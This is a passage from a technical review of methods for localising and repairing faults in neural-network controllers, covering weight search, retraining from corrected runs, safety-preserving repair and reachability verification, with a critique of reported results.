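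A rise in output was the best criterion overall, followed by a simple threshold and a steady rise. The worst were a steady fall, a large fall, and staying among the *k* highest. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a neuron matters less to the decision while its output is falling. That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small, and no criterion was best on every benchmark.

The winning criterion also did no better than chance on the larger condenser network, and barely better than chance on one of the cruise-control benchmarks. The thresholds may be part of the reason. The lowest threshold tested worked best, and it equals the smallest output recorded for any neuron. With a threshold that low, almost every neuron in some networks may count as active in almost every run, which would leave no difference in activity between passing and failing runs.

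Lyu and colleagues compared test suites of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 tests. Each increase in size brought a statistically significant improvement, but the effects were small, even between 20 tests and 100. If simulations take a lot of time or compute, a small suite may be enough for a first ranking, provided it contains both passing and failing runs.

The two studies disagree about the best scoring formula. Kulczynski2 came first for SpectAcle and Tarantula came last. For Tactical, Tarantula came first and Kulczynski2 was among the weaker formulas. Tarantula is

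[*ef* / (*ef* + *nf*)] / [*ef* / (*ef* + *nf*) + *ep* / (*ep* + *np*)]

A weight active for one of 100 decisions in failing runs, and never in passing runs, gets the highest possible Tarantula score of 1 but a Kulczynski2 score of about 0.5. Tarantula may therefore be more prone than Kulczynski2 to errors from rare coincidences when a tool counts thousands of separate decisions. Lyu and colleagues explain the SpectAcle result by the importance of activity in failing runs, and the Tactical result by the importance of activity in passing runs. Both explanations came after the results, so an engineer with a new controller has little basis for choosing a formula in advance.

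### Are injected faults like real ones?

Every detection rate above comes from working controllers in which somebody altered a few weights. A controller that fails because of poor training may have no small faulty part to find. If its training data contained too few emergency stops, or if training ended too early, the mistake could affect every weight in the network. SpectAcle and Tactical would still produce a top 20%, even if the fault were not concentrated there.

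Research on classifiers gives some reason for concern. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two kinds of injected faults with 86 real bugs in training data and training programs. The first kind were mistakes made before training, such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. The second were changes to a trained network, such as adding noise to its weights or switching off neurons. The second kind is much closer to the method used to test SpectAcle and Tactical.

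The study measured the realism of injected faults in two ways. Suppose an injected fault makes a classifier mislabel 10 test images that it used to get right, a real bug does the same to 40, and 6 images are in both groups. The coupling strength is the share of images revealing the injected fault that also reveal the real one, which is 6/10, or 0.6. The behavioural similarity is the overlap divided by all the affected images, which is 6/44, or about 0.14. Because training is partly random, the study trained each network five times and used the probability that each image revealed the fault.

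Faults injected before training were more realistic on both measures. They had the highest typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 bugs and the highest typical similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. But even these faults were not very similar to the real bugs, with a median similarity between about 0.15 and 0.25 for most types. For every type of change to a trained network, the median was below 0.20. Changes to weights and neurons were generally more realistic than adding or removing whole layers, and the most realistic of them came close to the least realistic faults injected before training.

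These figures do not apply directly to controllers because the study covered only classifiers. Its changes to trained networks also usually affected a set proportion of the weights or neurons, whereas Lyu and colleagues altered at most five weights. Still, the results suggest that a method's success on altered weights is a poor predictor of its success on real training mistakes.

Testing on real faults would avoid the problem, but good collections are scarce. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 305 supposedly real faults from five collections. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original bug report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 (15.4%) met all the conditions. After relaxing the data conditions for one type of fault, they reproduced 49 of the 90 faults they tried.

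This also weakens the evidence from Ahmed and colleagues. Of their 86 real bugs, 67 came from three of the collections that Jahangirova and colleagues examined. Ahmed and colleagues required each bug to run and to change the network's behaviour, but did not require it to match the original report. Some of the "real" bugs may therefore have been partly artificial too. Humbatova and colleagues used only 9 real faults in their comparison of debugging tools and generated the rest with a fault-injection tool.

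Lyu and colleagues partly answer the objection that their faults are artificial. For Tactical, they also trained six controllers that failed without deliberate changes to the weights. They varied the training algorithm and network size until a controller failed some of its tests. The six controllers had between 450 and 1,800 weights and initially passed between 53% and 89% of their tests. Tactical picked suspicious neurons using the criterion and formula that had done best on the injected faults. A search program changed the weights of those neurons, and all six controllers then passed every test.

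This is better evidence than the SpectAcle repair test, because nobody chose the list of neurons knowing in advance which were faulty. It suggests that changing part of a badly trained network can be enough to repair it, at least on the tests used. It does not show that Tactical found the right part. These networks have hundreds of adjustable weights, and Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the search would have succeeded just as well with neurons chosen at random.

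## Repair by searching for new weight values

Once engineers have a list of suspicious weights, they can search for better values for those weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Nobody knows the right values in advance, so a program has to try many candidate sets. It puts each set into the controller, simulates the whole system on a test suite, and scores the set by the safety rate, so engineers don't have to judge individual control decisions.

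*Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ContrRep, a tool that repairs controllers by searching for new weight values. It uses the same search algorithm as Arachne, a repair tool for classifiers.

### Differential evolution

The safety rate changes in jumps of one test, and ContrRep treats the plant as a black box, so it cannot calculate which way to move a weight. The algorithm it uses, differential evolution, needs only the scores. It keeps a population of candidates, each with a value for every suspicious weight, and improves them over many rounds, or generations. The standard version works as follows:

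1. Create the first candidates at random.
2. For each candidate, pick three others. Subtract one of them from another, scale the difference, and add it to the third.
3. Mix the result with the current candidate, taking some weights from each.
4. Score the mixture. If it does at least as well as the current candidate, it takes that candidate's place.
5. Go back to step 2 until the generations run out, then return the best candidate.

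For example, suppose the three other candidates have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for one weight, and the scaling factor is 0.5. The new value is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.7. The candidates differ widely at first, so the steps are large. The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike, and if that happens too early, the search can get stuck on a mediocre repair.

### How far a weight can move

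ContrRep searches for each new weight between half and twice its current value. A weight of 0.4 can move between 0.2 and 0.8, and a weight of −0.4 between −0.8 and −0.2. This keeps the search space small, but no weight can change sign. If a fault turned 0.4 into −0.4, the search cannot restore the original value and has to compensate by changing other weights.

Such faults were probably common in the experiments. Lyu and colleagues replaced ten weights in each network with random values between the network's smallest and largest weights. If that range is roughly centred on zero, each new value has about an even chance of having the wrong sign, so the chance that all ten have the right sign is about one in a thousand. Each would also have to be within a factor of two of the original. The search could therefore almost never restore the original network and had to find a different network that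 worked.

### Results on four controllers

Lyu and colleagues tested ContrRep on two cruise-control networks and two fuel-control networks. The car had to keep its distance and stay below a speed limit for 50 seconds, and the engine had to keep its air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of a reference value for 30 seconds. The original networks passed all 100 tests. With ten weights altered, they passed between 20 and 52.

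Lyu and colleagues gave ContrRep a list of the ten altered weights rather than using a localisation tool to find them. They then gave it longer lists that also included two or four healthy weights. They ran each search ten times because differential evolution is partly random. The table shows the average safety rates.

| System | Weights in network | Before repair | Altered weights only | Two healthy weights added | Four healthy weights added |
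|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 450 | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise control | 1,800 | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel control | 450 | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel control | 675 | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

The average safety rate rose in every setting but never reached 100%. The gains may be smaller on new tests, because the same 100 tests guided the search and produced the final score. Each system had only one faulty version, so the ten repetitions show how much the search results vary by chance, but not how well ContrRep handles different faults.

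Some repairs also caused regressions. ContrRep broke less than 1% of the passing tests for cruise control, between 2% and 8% for the smaller fuel network, and between 16% and 36% for the larger one. The 36% comes from the list with four healthy weights, where the shares of repaired and broken tests imply a safety rate of about 46%, not the reported 59.6%. For the list with two healthy weights, the figures are consistent, and ContrRep broke 35% of the passing tests.

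The scoring rule allows these regressions because it counts only total passes. A candidate that repairs ten tests and breaks five scores higher than one that repairs four and breaks none. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem in some applications and leave a version that avoids regressions to future work.

### Why healthy weights sometimes helped

Adding healthy weights to the list made repair worse in the larger fuel and cruise-control networks, but better in both 450-weight networks. Worse repair is the expected result, since the search wastes effort on healthy weights and may damage them. In the larger fuel network, adding two healthy weights cut the final safety rate from 73% to 44%. In the larger cruise-control network, adding two made little difference, and adding four lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points.

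Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to population size, which they set to five times the number of weights in the list. The search had 50 candidates per generation with ten weights, 60 with twelve and 70 with fourteen. Because the population grew with the list, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the healthy weights from that of the larger search.

The healthy weights may also have helped directly, since changing one could compensate for an altered weight that is stuck with the wrong sign. Running all three lists with the same population size would show whether this happens.

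Lists from a real localisation tool would be much less precise. Ten of the fourteen weights on the longest list were faulty, whereas nearly all the weights on a typical SpectAcle list are healthy. Such a list may also miss some faulty weights. Lyu and colleagues did not test ContrRep on lists that omit faulty weights, so these results give little indication of how it would perform with a real tool.

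### The cost of simulation

Each search ran for 50 generations of 50 candidates, with 100 simulated tests per candidate, for a total of 250,000 tests. The longest list usually needed 350,000. In the SpectAcle experiments, 100 tests took about five minutes. At that speed, 250,000 tests would take almost nine days on one computer. Engineers can shorten this by simulating the candidates of a generation in parallel.

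A longer list would make the search far slower, so imprecise localisation adds time even if it does no harm to the repair. Under the same rules, a list of 90 weights, the top 20% of a 450-weight network, would need 450 candidates per generation and 2.25 million tests, or about 78 days of simulation. Repair would take even longer for controllers with slower simulators. *Automated Repair of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Valle, 2025) lists long test times among the main problems in the field.

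### Skipping tests by robustness value

A faster version of ContrRep uses the robustness values from the original faulty controller to decide which tests to run. It assumes that a failing test with a robustness of −0.1 is easier to repair than one with −5, and that a passing test with a value of +0.1 is easier to break than one with +5. It scores each candidate in two stages:

- Run the originally failing tests, starting with the one closest to passing. At the first test that still fails, stop and count all the remaining ones as failures.
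- Run the originally passing tests, starting with the one closest to failing. At the first test that still passes, stop and count all the remaining ones as passes.

Suppose the original controller fails 80 tests and passes 20. A candidate repairs the three easiest failing tests but not the fourth. It breaks the most fragile passing test but not the next one. The faster version runs six tests instead of 100 and gives the candidate a score of 3 + 19 = 22 passes.

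The savings shrink as the candidates improve, because a candidate that repairs more of the failing tests has to be run on more of them. The full version ran between 1.8 and 6.3 times as many tests as the faster version. Lyu and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude reduction in 7 of the 12 settings, but their test counts do not support this.

| System | Reduction in tests | Change in safety rate (percentage points) |
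|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 3.5 to 4.0 times | −3 to −10 |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 5.6 to 6.3 times | +3 to −2 |
| Fuel control, 450 weights | 1.8 to 2.3 times | 0 to −16 |
| Fuel control, 675 weights | 2.9 to 3.0 times | −1 to −22 |

The median loss was about 2 points, but in three settings it was 10 points or more. The shortcut can also miss regressions, because the check stops if even one fragile test still passes. With four healthy weights on the list, the faster version broke 20% of the passing tests on the smaller fuel network, compared with 2% for the full version. On the larger fuel network, though, it broke fewer than the full version.

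When the list held only the altered weights of the larger cruise-control network, the faster version did slightly better than the full search, averaging 83.3% against 80.5%. Lyu and colleagues found that the full search had favoured candidates that repaired some of the hardest tests but not the easy ones, and then failed to improve them. The faster version counts a hard test only after the candidate has repaired all the easier ones, which steered the search towards candidates with more room to improve.

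Both versions ran for the same number of generations in the comparison, so the faster one used far fewer simulations. It might have matched or beaten the full version if it had used the simulations it saved to run more generations.

### Larger networks and regressions

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) used differential evolution on a much larger network, a transformer that classifies images. It changed 472 of about 4.7 million weights in one part of the network. Its score adds the share of correct answers the network keeps and the share of targeted mistakes it fixes, with a multiplier on the second share. The score also gives partial credit when a wrong answer gets closer to the right one. ContrRep gives no such credit, so a candidate that raises a test's robustness from −5 to −0.1 gains nothing.

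On images that the search had not used, repair corrected 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on average and made 1.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Searching over the same number of randomly chosen weights corrected only 8.3% of the mistakes, so the choice of weights mattered. Lyu and colleagues did not make this comparison for ContrRep. Random choice would probably do better in a 450-weight controller, where each weight has more influence.

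The network had far more correct answers than targeted mistakes, so even a break rate of 1.5% can mean that a repair breaks more answers than it fixes. In one case, the repair corrected about 20 of 21 targeted mistakes and broke about 80 of some 9,100 correct answers. Changing the multiplier from 1 to 10 had no significant effect on either rate, so rewarding a search for preserving correct behaviour does not guarantee few regressions.

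A stricter approach is to reject any repair that breaks behaviour that already works. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) sets this goal for controllers. The repaired controller should still succeed from every starting state where the original did.

Engineers can also limit regressions by changing weights that matter only in the failing situations. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports such a repair in a robot that misunderstood certain words. A language model edited only the part of the network that represents 65 word fragments. On 765 new instructions, the edit fixed 48 failures and caused 4 new ones. Outcomes did not change for the 430 instructions without those fragments. But in 13 further sessions, the language model rejected its own edits 12 times, and the one it kept brought no significant improvement.

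Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had a language model repair physical mistakes, such as a gripper that hovers above a bell without pressing it. The model changed about 6,000 of the robot network's 3.35 billion weights, using neurons that were almost never active. Three of the five repairs worked on new scenes:

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken |
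|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference, and reversing the bell edit made the robot hover more often. This is good evidence that the specific edits caused the improvement. But the hammer and basket repairs each caused failures in about 11% of the scenes that had worked before.

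### Language models compared with search

Language models can also repair small controllers, often with far fewer simulations. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) traces the idea to a November 2026 blog post by MIT researchers. In one of their experiments, GPT-6 Astra repaired a simulated car's controller by altering about 6,000 weights in a single reply, without testing the change. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which needed to change only 387 weights.

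A successful repair does not identify the faulty weights. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) tested this by planting a fault in a small network. In one version, a language model repaired the network in 4 of 18 attempts, but none of the four edits was the one that would have undone the fault. ContrRep's repairs call for the same caution, because it usually could not restore the original weights.

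Oksanen compared language models with an evolution strategy, a search that makes random changes to all the weights and keeps those that help. The controller was a network with 253 weights, trained to steer a tractor with fast steering. In a simulation of a tractor with slower steering, it strayed more than 2 metres from the path on 352 of 512 test paths. Each method could try up to 25 sets of weights, with 64 simulated drives for each. Oksanen also gave the evolution strategy a longer run with 1,000 attempts.

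| Method | Simulated drives | Failures on 512 new paths |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 352 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,600 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,600 | 1 |
| Evolution strategy, five runs | 1,600 | 1 to 28 |
| Longer evolution strategy, five runs | 64,000 | 1 to 9 |

The language models needed less simulation, but Oksanen ran only one repair session with each and developed the prompt during those sessions. Both sessions succeeded but produced very different repairs. GPT-6 Astra adjusted 144 weights, while Claude set 227 to zero and wrote a new controller into the network. Both repaired networks later steered a real tractor around a test course without an operator having to intervene. Without any simulated feedback, a version of Claude removed all the failures in only 2 of 10 attempts.

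The evolution strategy also did well without a list of suspicious weights. It had advantages over ContrRep, since it could change the sign of a weight and its score included the distance from the path as well as the number of failures. The fault was also different, because it did not come from altering individual weights. Still, the result suggests that a search can repair a network this small without localisation.

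Retraining gave the most accurate controller. The best training run started from the same faulty network and used 20 million simulated time steps, or about 16,700 full drives. The resulting controller had no failures on the 512 new paths, and its average error was 2.8 centimetres, compared with 7.8 for the GPT-6 Astra repair.

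## Repair by correcting decisions and retraining

ContrRep searches for new weights without first determining what the controller should have done. Engineers can instead find better decisions for the failing runs and retrain the network to make them. This approach doesn't need a list of suspicious weights, but it does need a way to find the better decisions.

### AutoRepair: searching for a safer run

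Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, get these decisions from a search. Their tool works as follows:

1. Run the system on many random inputs and keep the runs that violate the requirement.
2. Use trace diagnostics to find when each violation starts and ends.
3. Search for a patch, which replaces the controller's decisions over one stretch of the run. It must start no later than the violation onset and end no later than the violation does.
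4. Run the system again on the same input, with the original controller in charge before and after the patch. If the new run contains another violation, return to step 2.
5. Add the states and decisions from the safe run to the training data, and retrain the network.

A patch has a start, an end and four control values joined by straight lines. A genetic algorithm searches for patches that give a high robustness value but change the original decisions as little and as briefly as possible. These aims conflict, so it returns a set of compromises. Lyu and colleagues tried three rules for choosing among them. MinSat takes the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, Similar takes the safe patch closest to the original decisions, and Random takes any safe patch.

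In the cruise-control run, the patch could start at any time up to the onset at 2.3 seconds. The search has to find by simulation that braking must begin by 1.0 seconds.

### Results on six controllers

Lyu and colleagues trained two networks each for cruise control, fuel control and a water tank. All six networks failed some runs after ordinary training, so the study needed no injected faults. The tool corrected the failed runs among 10,000 random ones. The table gives the safety rates on 1,000 new runs.

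| System | Neurons in each of three layers | Before | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 10 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control | 30 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control | 15 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control | 30 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank | 5 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank | 15 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

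The safety rate rose in 12 of the 18 cases and fell in 6. In the worst case, a cruise controller passed 974 runs before the repair and 760 after it, so at least 214 runs that used to pass now failed.

No rule was reliably best. MinSat badly damaged one cruise controller and gave the best result on the other. Lyu and colleagues say the quality of retraining may be one reason for the failures. They report a single safety rate for each case, so the differences between rules could partly be due to chance in training. They also did not retrain a network for the same length of time without the corrections, so it is unclear how much the corrections themselves contributed.

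An engineer could try all three rules and keep the best controller. On every system, the rule with the highest safety rate on the 10,000 repair runs also had the highest rate on new runs. The controllers chosen this way gained between 0.4 and 14.2 percentage points, although the two smallest gains were only four or five extra passes in 1,000.

Correcting one failing run took between 3 and 11 minutes on average, depending on the system. Correcting all 1,800 failing runs of the larger cruise controller would take nearly 12 days on one machine. Lyu and colleagues used 20 machines in parallel. The computing time grows with the number of failures, whereas ContrRep's grows with the number of weights on its list.

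### Why a correction can be wrong for a nearby state

A patch corrects one run, but training generalises it to every similar state. It can be wrong in those states because the search selected it using the known outcome of the original run.

Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 21 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and the car ahead is about to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. If the controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the closing speed falls by 5 metres per second each second and the smallest gap is 11 metres. The search can accept this gentle braking because it replays the same input every time. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed instead, the same braking lets the gap shrink to 8.5 metres. The network's inputs are speeds and distances, which are identical in the two runs when braking starts, so it cannot learn to brake harder in only one of them.

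A correction can also fail if the retrained network reproduces it with small errors. A MinSat patch for the original run would brake at the full 5 metres per second squared from a gap of just over 20 metres. If the retrained network brakes at 4.5 in those states, the gap shrinks to about 8.9 metres, which violates the safety requirement. A patch that started braking at a gap of 25 metres would still meet the requirement with the same error, with almost 4 metres to spare. A patch with a larger safety margin is therefore a better training example, even if it changes the original decisions more.

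The retrained network may drift into states that no training example covers. *DAgger*, a standard imitation learning method, addresses this by repeating the correction. In each round, as *OPTED* (2026) describes it, engineers run the current network, have an expert label the states it reaches, add these labelled states to the training data and retrain. The new examples come from the network's own mistakes. AutoRepair could follow the same cycle by searching for new patches after each round of training.

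### Corrections from an expert driver

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a much larger network, which reads a camera image, writes a short plan in words and outputs a path. A conventional driving program with access to the simulator's true data monitors the network's driving and takes over for 2.5 seconds if, for example, it predicts a collision within one second.

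The network learns mostly emergency braking from such a late takeover, so Gao and colleagues also label the one-second period before it. They have no expert driving decisions for that period, so they train the network to write a suitable warning, which influences the path. In the first round, this raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds but barely changed the share of routes completed without a violation.

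After three rounds, the network completed 73.7% of 220 new routes without a violation, up from 64.8%. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 84.8 to 89.7. Results were best when 20% of the training examples came from the takeovers and the seconds before them, and worst when all of them came from there. Training only on failures can overwrite what the network has already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

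The expert also limits what the network can learn. It completed only 83.5% of the routes, and it used information that the network's front camera could not provide. Gao and colleagues suggest that this missing information explains the smaller gains in later rounds. The problem resembles the hindsight problem in AutoRepair, because the right decision may depend on information the network does not have.

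### Choosing training scenes from failures

*From Failures to Fixes* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SERA, a tool that selects existing recordings that resemble the failures, so no new corrections are needed. A language model reads the driving logs and describes patterns such as late braking near junctions. SERA ranks 1,000 recorded driving clips by how well they match these patterns. The language model then replaces redundant clips and looks for failures that the selection does not cover. Engineers fine-tune the driving network on the final selection.

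The table gives the share of 220 routes that each network completed successfully.

| Driving network | No fine-tuning | Random clips | Clips matched to failures | Full SERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.12% | 6.85% | 7.52% | 9.58% |
| VAD | 8.51% | 7.10% | 7.90% | 9.89% |
| TCP | 22.34% | 20.00% | 21.20% | 23.92% |

Fine-tuning on random clips or on the first set of matched clips made all three networks worse. Only the revised selection helped, by about three routes in 220. Xia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. They also do not say whether the routes that supplied the failure logs were separate from the 220 used for scoring. A fourth, simpler network completed no routes with or without SERA.

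The larger improvement in the study by Gao and colleagues may be partly due to their choice of data. Their examples came from states that the network itself had reached, while SERA's came from recordings of other drives. But the two studies used different networks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data.

### Practising with a reward

Reinforcement learning can retrain a network without a corrected decision for each state. The network tries different decisions in simulation, and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Gao and colleagues add a reinforcement learning stage after training on the expert's corrections. For each recorded failure, the network proposes eight responses. A two-second simulation scores them, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the expert's path. With this stage, the network succeeded on about one more route in 220. The other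 vehicles replayed their recorded movements during training, so the network could not learn how they would react to it.

Engineers can also recreate failures from real roads. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a learned simulator that generates camera views in response to the car's actions. A replay starts from a recording made before the failure, so the driving network has time to act differently. The developers have also trained driving networks with the simulator, but the only reported evidence of improvement is their road testers' impression.

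Rewarding safety alone may give a controller too little guidance during retraining. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* tests STLGym, which uses robustness values as the reward, on five cruise controllers. After 200,000 further time steps of training, none of the controllers was safe in every simulated run, and some earned much less reward than before. The training changed about 41% of the controllers' behaviour on average.

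Supervised retraining did better in the same study, but it used more information. Engineers knew the exact boundary beyond which a collision was unavoidable, and a verifier supplied the failing states. They trained on corrections for these states together with safe decisions from the original controller. All the retrained controllers eventually passed verification, but retraining altered about 48% of the behaviour of one type of network and 97% of another. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the cycle of verification and retraining will end.

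### Protecting starting states that already work

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) presents ISAR, a method that aims to repair a control policy without breaking behaviour that already works. ISAR changes the weights directly, without computing corrected decisions. Unlike ContrRep, it can change every weight, and it protects selected starting states during the search.

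ISAR first divides the starting states into small regions. A verifier computes a safe over-estimate of the states reachable from each region. If this proves that every run from the region will pass, the region becomes protected. The method also simulates 100 starting states per region, and any region with a failure needs repair. It then repairs the failing regions one at a time, beginning with those closest to passing, by maximising

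*J* = mean robustness in the failing region + λ × mean log robustness in the protected regions

The means are over the sampled starting states, and λ sets the importance of protection. The logarithm drops steeply as robustness approaches zero, so *J* falls sharply when a protected run comes close to failing. For example, a drop in robustness from 1 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by 4.6.

The search uses simulated annealing, which adds a little random noise to all the weights. It keeps changes that improve *J* and sometimes accepts worse ones early on, which helps it escape local optima. But it rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail, even if the change improves *J*. Repaired regions are added to the protected set. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

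Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The region counts come from the earlier conference paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*.

| Regions | Underwater vehicle, before | After | Mountain car, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
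| No failure found, but no proof | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for mountain car. Every region with a proof before the repair still had one afterwards, but regions without a proof had no protection. In mountain car, ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 regions failed afterwards. The other 10 must come from the 11 regions without a proof where sampling had found no failure before the repair.

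Protection also reduced the number of repairs for the mountain car. Without it, the search repaired 36.1% of the failing regions, but 29 regions lost their proofs. For the underwater vehicle, the search repaired the same number of regions with or without protection, but 9 regions lost their proofs when protection was off.

Plain retraining did much worse on mountain car. The reinforcement-learning version that repaired the most regions fixed 27.3%, slightly more than ISAR, but about 89% of the proved regions lost their proofs. Two imitation methods repaired 4.8% and 6.7%, and a similar share of proofs was lost. A lost proof does not always mean a new failure, because the verifier can reject a safe region.

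The comparison also put retraining at a disadvantage. The reinforcement-learning methods trained only from failing starting states, with nothing to preserve the old behaviour. The imitation methods learned from a conventional controller that solved just 2 of 8,173 failing mountain-car starts, which gave them only 220 training examples. On the underwater vehicle, where they had 14,130 examples, neither imitation method caused any region to lose its proof, although both repaired fewer regions than ISAR.

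The search took 26 minutes for the underwater vehicle and 6 minutes for mountain car, but verification was far slower. One pass over the 900 mountain-car regions needs about 20 days of processor time, and ISAR needs two passes. Engineers can check regions in parallel, but verification takes so much processor time that ISAR uses samples during the search and leaves verification until the end.

### Retraining compared with weight search

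The methods for small controllers differ in what they need and in what they protect.

| Method | What it needs | Weights it can change | Regressions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrRep | Simulator and a list of suspicious weights | Those on the list | From under 1% to 36% of passing tests |
| AutoRepair | Simulator that accepts substitute decisions, and a training set-up | All | At least 22% of passing tests in the worst case |
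| ISAR | Simulator and verifier | All | No proved regions, but 10 others in mountain car |

The number of weights changed does not reliably indicate how risky a repair is. ContrRep's worst result came from changing at most 14 weights, while ISAR adjusted the whole network and kept every proof. In a small controller, each weight contributes to many decisions, so changing even a few can affect runs unrelated to the failure.

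For larger driving networks, one compromise is to train a small addition and leave the original network unchanged. *AXE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains 0.54 million new parameters and keeps all 48.3 million original ones fixed. It also penalises the new network for departing from the original's behaviour. This penalty addresses regressions more directly than limiting the number of trainable parameters, because even a small addition can change every decision. Gao and colleagues mix old examples into the training data for the same purpose.

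None of these studies compares retraining with a search over suspicious weights on the same faulty controllers, but AutoRepair's results show that retraining can repair controllers with ordinary training faults without the need to locate a faulty weight. Retraining is therefore the natural first attempt for an engineer who can obtain good corrections and still has the original training data, provided the engineer keeps the old controller in case the new one is worse.

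## Repair with a formal safety guarantee

Retraining can make a controller safer, but testing the retrained controller covers only some of its possible runs. ISAR runs a verifier only before and after its search, so failed proofs do not guide the search. Other methods use failed proofs to decide where to intervene, and stop when they can prove the whole set of starting states safe or give up.

### Pushing sets of states through the loop

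Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states instead of a single run. For the cruise-control car, the set might contain every gap from 29 to 31 metres and every closing speed from 9 to 11 metres per second. The analysis repeats four steps:

1. Bound the decisions the controller can make in these states.
2. Use the equations of the plant to bound the states that follow.
3. Check whether any of them are unsafe, which here means a gap below 10 metres.
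4. Start again from the new set.

After 0.1 seconds without braking, for example, the gap is between 27.9 and 30.1 metres.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of reachable states at each step is generally intractable for neural controllers and non-linear plants. Tools therefore normally compute a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain the exact set. If this over-estimate never touches the unsafe set, no run from the starting states can fail during the time analysed. If the over-estimate at one step also lies inside the one from the step before, all later over-estimates stay inside it too, and the system is safe forever.

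Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it reaches a given state. Their proof uses a network with three inputs and six hidden layers. Each time the network runs, it carries out one step of a very simple computer, and the plant only returns the output as the next input. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a system reaches a given state could also decide whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. The result concerns runs of unlimited length and algorithms that must handle every system, so it does not rule out proofs for a limited time or for particular controllers.

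### A failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe

Suppose the cruise-control car can reach two states, both of them safe. In the first, the gap is 21 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the car needs 20 metres to brake in time. In the second, the gap is 17 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, so it needs 16.4 metres. The smallest box around both states also contains a gap of 17 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, from which a violation is unavoidable. The analysis therefore reports a possible violation that no run can produce.

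These errors can build up, because each step starts from the over-estimate of the last. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an example from the branch of the competition that verifies neural controllers. A spacecraft has to obey a speed limit as it approaches a dock. The simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time", so CORA could neither prove nor disprove that the spacecraft obeys the limit. Across its 23 test cases, CORA proved 14 safe (one of them for a reduced set of starting states), confirmed violations in 7 and was inconclusive on the other 2.

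Tools can tighten the estimate by splitting the set into smaller pieces and analysing each one. They can also split the analysis by whether a neuron is active or inactive, as *Closing the Loop* does. Splitting takes time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify one robot navigation controller that required repeated splitting, but 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single states.

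### Provable repair of a single network

For a network that works outside a control loop, engineers can state repair as a precise problem. One version, from *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), is to change at most *k* parameters so that every input in a set *A* produces an output in a set *B*. This is hard in general because the same change has to work for every input in *A*.

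It becomes much easier if only the last layer can change. The earlier layers then produce fixed numbers for each input, and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the last hidden layer outputs 2 and 1 in some state, and the last weights are 0.5 and −3. The commanded acceleration is 1 − 3 = −2. To make it −4 or lower without touching the bias, the changes to the two weights must satisfy

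2Δ₁ + Δ₂ ≤ −2

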